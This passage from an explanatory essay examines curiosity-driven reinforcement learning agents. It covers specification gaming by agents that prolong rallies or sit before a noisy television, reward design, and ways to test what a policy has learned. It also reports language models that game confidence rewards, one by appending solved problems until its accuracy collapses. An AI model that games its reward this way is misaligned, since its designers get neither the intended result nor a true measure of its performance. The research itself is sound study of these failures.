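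An agent's score alone isn't enough to tell whether both links hold. If OpenAI is right about Bowling, the agent scored well only because the scoreboard flashes after strikes. In Mario, a pit stopped the 2017 agent and kept its score low, even though both novelty and progress lay beyond the pit.

Prediction error can also be uncorrelated with progress even when it correlates fairly well with novelty and novelty correlates fairly well with progress. If both of those correlations are 0.7, the correlation between prediction error and progress can be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1. It is 0.49 if prediction error and progress are uncorrelated after controlling for novelty.

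Even a strong correlation between prediction error and novelty may break down during training, because training draws the agent to places where error is high but novelty is low. Imagine 99 places where prediction error exactly equals novelty, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Add one television with a novelty of 0 and an error of 1. Across all 100 places, error and novelty still correlate at 0.94, so the proxy would look good if someone checked it before training. But the error at the other 99 places shrinks as the agent visits them, while the television's stays at 1, so the television eventually gives more reward than any other place.

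### Whether this is specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block upside down instead.

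To apply the definition, we need to know what the designers intended, which isn't obvious for curiosity-only agents. One answer is that nobody specified a task, so the agents had nothing to game. Burda and colleagues wanted to see what agents do with curiosity alone, and treated the score as only a proxy for exploration. An agent that prolongs rallies is doing what its reward favors, and the researchers learned something by watching it.

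The other answer is that the researchers judged the agents by score, regardless of what they rewarded. They counted the games in which an agent outscored random play and described some agents as doing worse than random. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) deliberately uses a similar arrangement. Its small test worlds include a performance function that measures how well the agent behaves, but the agent never receives it. If the Atari score has that role, a Pong agent that learns to extend rallies but still loses has served another objective to the detriment of its score.

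OpenAI also had an intermediate purpose, hoping that a generic reward would give agents basic competence in many environments without anyone having to design a reward for each. Long rallies achieve that purpose because the agent learns to control the paddle and return the ball, but sitting in front of a television does not. On this reading, which seems the fairest to what the researchers wrote, only the television is a case of specification gaming. It is an odd case, though, because the researchers installed the television to demonstrate the problem.

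Krakovna and colleagues point out that whether exploiting a loophole is good or bad depends on the purpose. It shows someone testing a learning algorithm that the algorithm can find ways to get reward, but it is a failure for someone who needs the blocks stacked. They also count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. This matters for curiosity because the formula stays nearly the same from game to game, so the environment determines most of what it rewards.

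They expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve, since a weak algorithm may never find the loophole. In Pong, for example, the same improvements raise both the curiosity reward and the score while the agent is still learning to return the ball. The two conflict only once the agent is good enough to choose between continuing a rally and ending it, so scores from early training make curiosity look like a better proxy than it is.

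The term applies more clearly once researchers add curiosity to a score they care about. The two-room agent in Montezuma's Revenge is one example. Krakovna and colleagues describe another, a boat-racing agent that received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It went in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. They note that such extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ has the form

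γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns each situation a fixed value. Over an endless run, every term cancels except −Φ of the starting situation, so the agent gets the same total whatever it does. Prediction error doesn't have this form. It is never negative, and some routes collect more of it than others. A curiosity reward that fades to zero eventually stops affecting the choice of policy, but noise can keep it going.

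Designers can also protect the task by limiting the size of the curiosity bonus. *CDE* (2025) describes a bonus for language models that is larger when a model assigns a low probability to its own answer. Without a limit, a model might learn to write unlikely answers that are wrong, so the method caps the bonus at a fraction of the original reward. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) also keeps a reward for correct answers and adds an RND bonus computed from the language model's internal activity.

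### Choosing a reward for its results

A reward doesn't have to resemble the goal to be a good proxy for it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed judging rewards by what agents achieve with them. Their best reward is

r_best = the r that maximizes the average of F(h)

- r is one of a set of possible reward functions.
- h is the history of an agent that learns with reward r in an environment drawn at random from some range.
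- F is a fitness function, which gives the whole history a score for what the designer, or evolution, cares about.

The agent learns only from the reward r, not from the fitness F. In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty.

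The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Many led to higher fitness than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of those also penalized thirst. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 when it was thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. The size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough. The Pong agent's rallies are a similar failure, because behavior that helps achieve a goal takes time away from achieving it.

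A second experiment produced something closer to curiosity. The grid had two boxes, and the agent could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the first half of their lives, when doing so didn't increase their fitness, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

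The same standard works for games if we take the score as the fitness function. In the comparison by Matusch and colleagues, agents rewarded for curiosity scored higher than agents rewarded for points in Montezuma's Revenge, but lower in Seaquest. So whether curiosity is a good proxy depends on which games we include and how much weight we give each one.

How well curiosity works as a proxy also depends on the agent. An agent that could work out the consequences of every action would need no reward other than the score. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat choosing an agent's reward as a separate optimization problem for the designer, and argue that a well-chosen reward can make up for the agent's limits. Curiosity does this in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent pressing buttons at random almost never finds points to learn from.

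None of the 2018 agents trained on the score, but Burda and colleagues compared scores when they chose which features the forward model should predict. The scores therefore influenced the curiosity reward, though probably only slightly, since four options are too few to tailor a reward to dozens of games.

Singh and colleagues used tiny environments and rewards that depended on a few facts, such as whether the agent was thirsty. None of those rewards faded with experience, as prediction error does. Their experiments show that a search for fitness can produce a reward for exploring, but not that such a search would find prediction error in Atari games.

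### What survival and rallies show about goals

Curiosity-only agents learned to avoid game over and to avoid ending a rally, even though their reward had no term for either. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to avoid an ending as a means to some other reward, but it doesn't show that the agent anticipates the ending.

An example with invented numbers shows how training can produce this behavior without foresight. Suppose an enemy approaches, and the agent is equally likely to jump or keep walking. It gets a return of 100 if it survives and 22 if it dies. It survives 90% of the time when it jumps and 20% of the time when it walks.

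| Action | Average return | Compared with the value estimate of 64.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 22 = 92.2 | +27.3 |
| Walk | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 22 = 37.6 | −27.3 |

PPO makes jumping more probable when the screen shows an enemy like this one. After enough repetitions, the agent nearly always jumps, and the policy needs only to recognize the enemy. It doesn't have to represent death, the restart or the unexplored ground further on, because the returns used in training already reflected their effect on reward.

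For the same reason, an agent that seeks out new places need not represent novelty as a goal. In the August 2018 setup, the policy never receives the forward model's prediction error as an input, so deleting the forward model after training would not change how the agent plays.

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued more generally that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent. In algorithms such as PPO, reward strengthens whatever behavior led to it. The resulting agent may pursue things that went along with reward in training, such as reaching the right side of the screen, rather than the reward itself. The writer Gwern argued in a reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, contrasts the two views and asks for proofs or experiments that would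 show which algorithms have reward as their target.

Separating the algorithm from the policy it produces resolves part of the disagreement. PPO adjusts a network to raise the return, so training targets reward, but the finished policy may or may not aim at reward itself. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the states an agent tries to bring about and the measure of success that shapes it. If training stops, the agent still chooses actions but no longer changes in response to that measure. An agent that keeps learning does both at once, which makes the two processes harder to tell apart.

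Turner's argument is weaker for an agent that plans by simulating several courses of action and picking the one with the highest predicted curiosity reward, because that agent uses the reward to decide what to do. The argument is strongest for the 2018 agents, which did no such planning.

### A frozen policy in a changed game

Researchers could find out more about what a policy has learned by freezing its weights and then altering the game. If they kept training the policy, any change in its behavior might come from learning on the new rewards that the altered game would produce.

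One test would be to place an unfamiliar object in a familiar room of Montezuma's Revenge, away from the door the agent normally uses. The agent should keep heading for the door if its policy has learned a route, and approach the object if its policy responds to unfamiliar things in general. Researchers would need to try many objects in many positions, because a network's arbitrary reaction to a strange image can look like interest.

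Changing what happens after death would reveal little about a frozen policy. The policy receives only four images and gets no further training, so it can't learn that the restart is different and should keep dodging enemies either way. The change can help show what the reward favors if training continues afterward.

Pathak and colleagues came close to a frozen-policy test in 2017 when they moved the Mario agent to new levels without further training. The agent got much less far on the night level than on the daytime one. If it had been drawn to unfamiliar scenery itself, the night level should have offered plenty of it. The result fits better with a policy that had learned to respond to particular sights. But the agent might also have failed because it could not make out the enemies and gaps in the new colors.

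In any test that changes the game, a policy that stops doing something may have a different aim from the one we assumed, or it may just be unable to cope with the change. The clearest results come from changes that leave the agent competent but make two possible aims lead to different behavior.

### How well the evidence supports the explanations

Many explanations of the 2018 behaviors began with people watching videos. OpenAI introduced its explanation of Bowling with "We think this is because", and Burda and colleagues said the idea about game designers "may be" the reason. These hypotheses are reasonable, but people can easily drop the hedges when they retell them.

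A video shows what an agent did, but several causes can produce the same footage. Viewers can also read a purpose into it. OpenAI wrote that an agent "tried to prolong the game", but the video didn't show intent. A plot of the reward during play, like the one Burda and colleagues made for Montezuma's Revenge, is better evidence because it shows which events were rewarded. It still doesn't show that the agent would behave differently if those events were no longer rewarded.

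The explanation for the attraction to noise is the best supported, because Jarrett and colleagues varied both the noise and the reward in the same maze. The explanations for avoiding death, for Pong's long rallies and for the Bowling results have had no comparable test.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a test with a different kind of agent. The algorithm it studies gives the agent a single target situation and no reward. Such agents explore widely and pick up skills before they ever reach the target, and it wasn't clear why.

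The algorithm learns to represent each situation as a list of numbers, ψ. It trains these lists to reflect which situations tend to follow one another. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that, under an assumption about how well this training works, the agent behaves as if it were collecting a hidden reward in each situation s:

r(s) = ψ(s) · ψ(g)

Here g is the target, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The reward is high when a situation resembles the target in the agent's current representation. At the start, all situations look alike, so everywhere seems promising. As the agent visits places without finding the target, training lowers their resemblance to it, which makes unvisited places more attractive. Once the agent finds the target, training raises the resemblance along the successful path, and the agent starts to repeat that path.

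They checked this account in several ways:

- **A simpler model.** They replaced the neural networks with a table that stored one list of numbers per situation. In a puzzle that involves moving disks between three locations, the agent still explored well. More visits went with less resemblance to the target before the agent solved the puzzle, and with more resemblance afterwards.
- **Removing a part.** When the table stored a separate similarity value for each pair of situations instead of lists, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The lists therefore matter, and neural networks are not essential.
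- **Moving the start.** They placed the agent closer to the target partway through training. It went to the nearest area that resembled the target in its representation, even when a shorter path led to the target itself.
- **Planting a decoy.** They gave a patch of one room the same representation as the target. The agent visited that room much more often, and made detours through the patch even in runs where it reached the real target.
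- **Repelling the agent.** They gave a whole room the opposite representation. The agent avoided it and found other routes.

The decoy is especially convincing evidence because the theory predicts a mistake that the agent would not make if it were searching directly for the target. Video of normal behavior could not have distinguished these two explanations.

These results don't apply directly to curiosity-only agents, which are rewarded for prediction error and have no target. The researchers also studied only tasks with a goal to reach, mostly in small mazes. But the method would still apply. In Pong, for example, researchers could leave the game unchanged and, during each serve, give the agent the average reward it gets during a rally. If its rallies then stopped getting longer, the low reward for familiar serves would be a likely cause of the earlier growth. In Bowling, they could remove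 the scoreboard from the images used to calculate prediction error but still show it to the agent.

### Claims about curious and confident AI

In 2023, Elon Musk said that a "maximally curious" AI would be good for people because humanity is more interesting than its absence. Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies is rarely good for the flies. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, or lose interest in people once it understood them. Alexander also argued that most formal definitions of curiosity would probably count something boring, such as random noise, as extremely interesting, and that training might instill something other than the curiosity its designers intended. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that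 keeping people healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths. The game experiments support two of Alexander's points on a small scale, since curious agents lose interest in what they can predict and noise attracts some of them. They can't show what a far more capable system would do, and Musk did not propose prediction error as the reward.

Some language models have been trained on a reward that, like curiosity, comes from the model itself, but that favors confidence, which is closer to the opposite of curiosity. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a model for assigning very uneven probabilities to the possible next words, a sign that it was sure of what to write. With no other reward, one model's accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached when trained on correct answers.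 When a frozen copy of the original model supplied the confidence scores, the model learned to inflate them by adding an already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that rewards for confidence or for agreement among a model's answers typically help at first and then do harm, because they strengthen whatever the model already believes. Training stayed stable on sets of 128 problems or fewer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that confidence is useful only while it correlates with correctness. Lu, Yang and colleagues (October 2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, reported that Zhao and colleagues' method kept raising confidence in two models while their accuracy on test problems fell to zero. Their own version reduced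 the late decline by rewarding an answer only if it beats most of the model's other answers at several levels of certainty.
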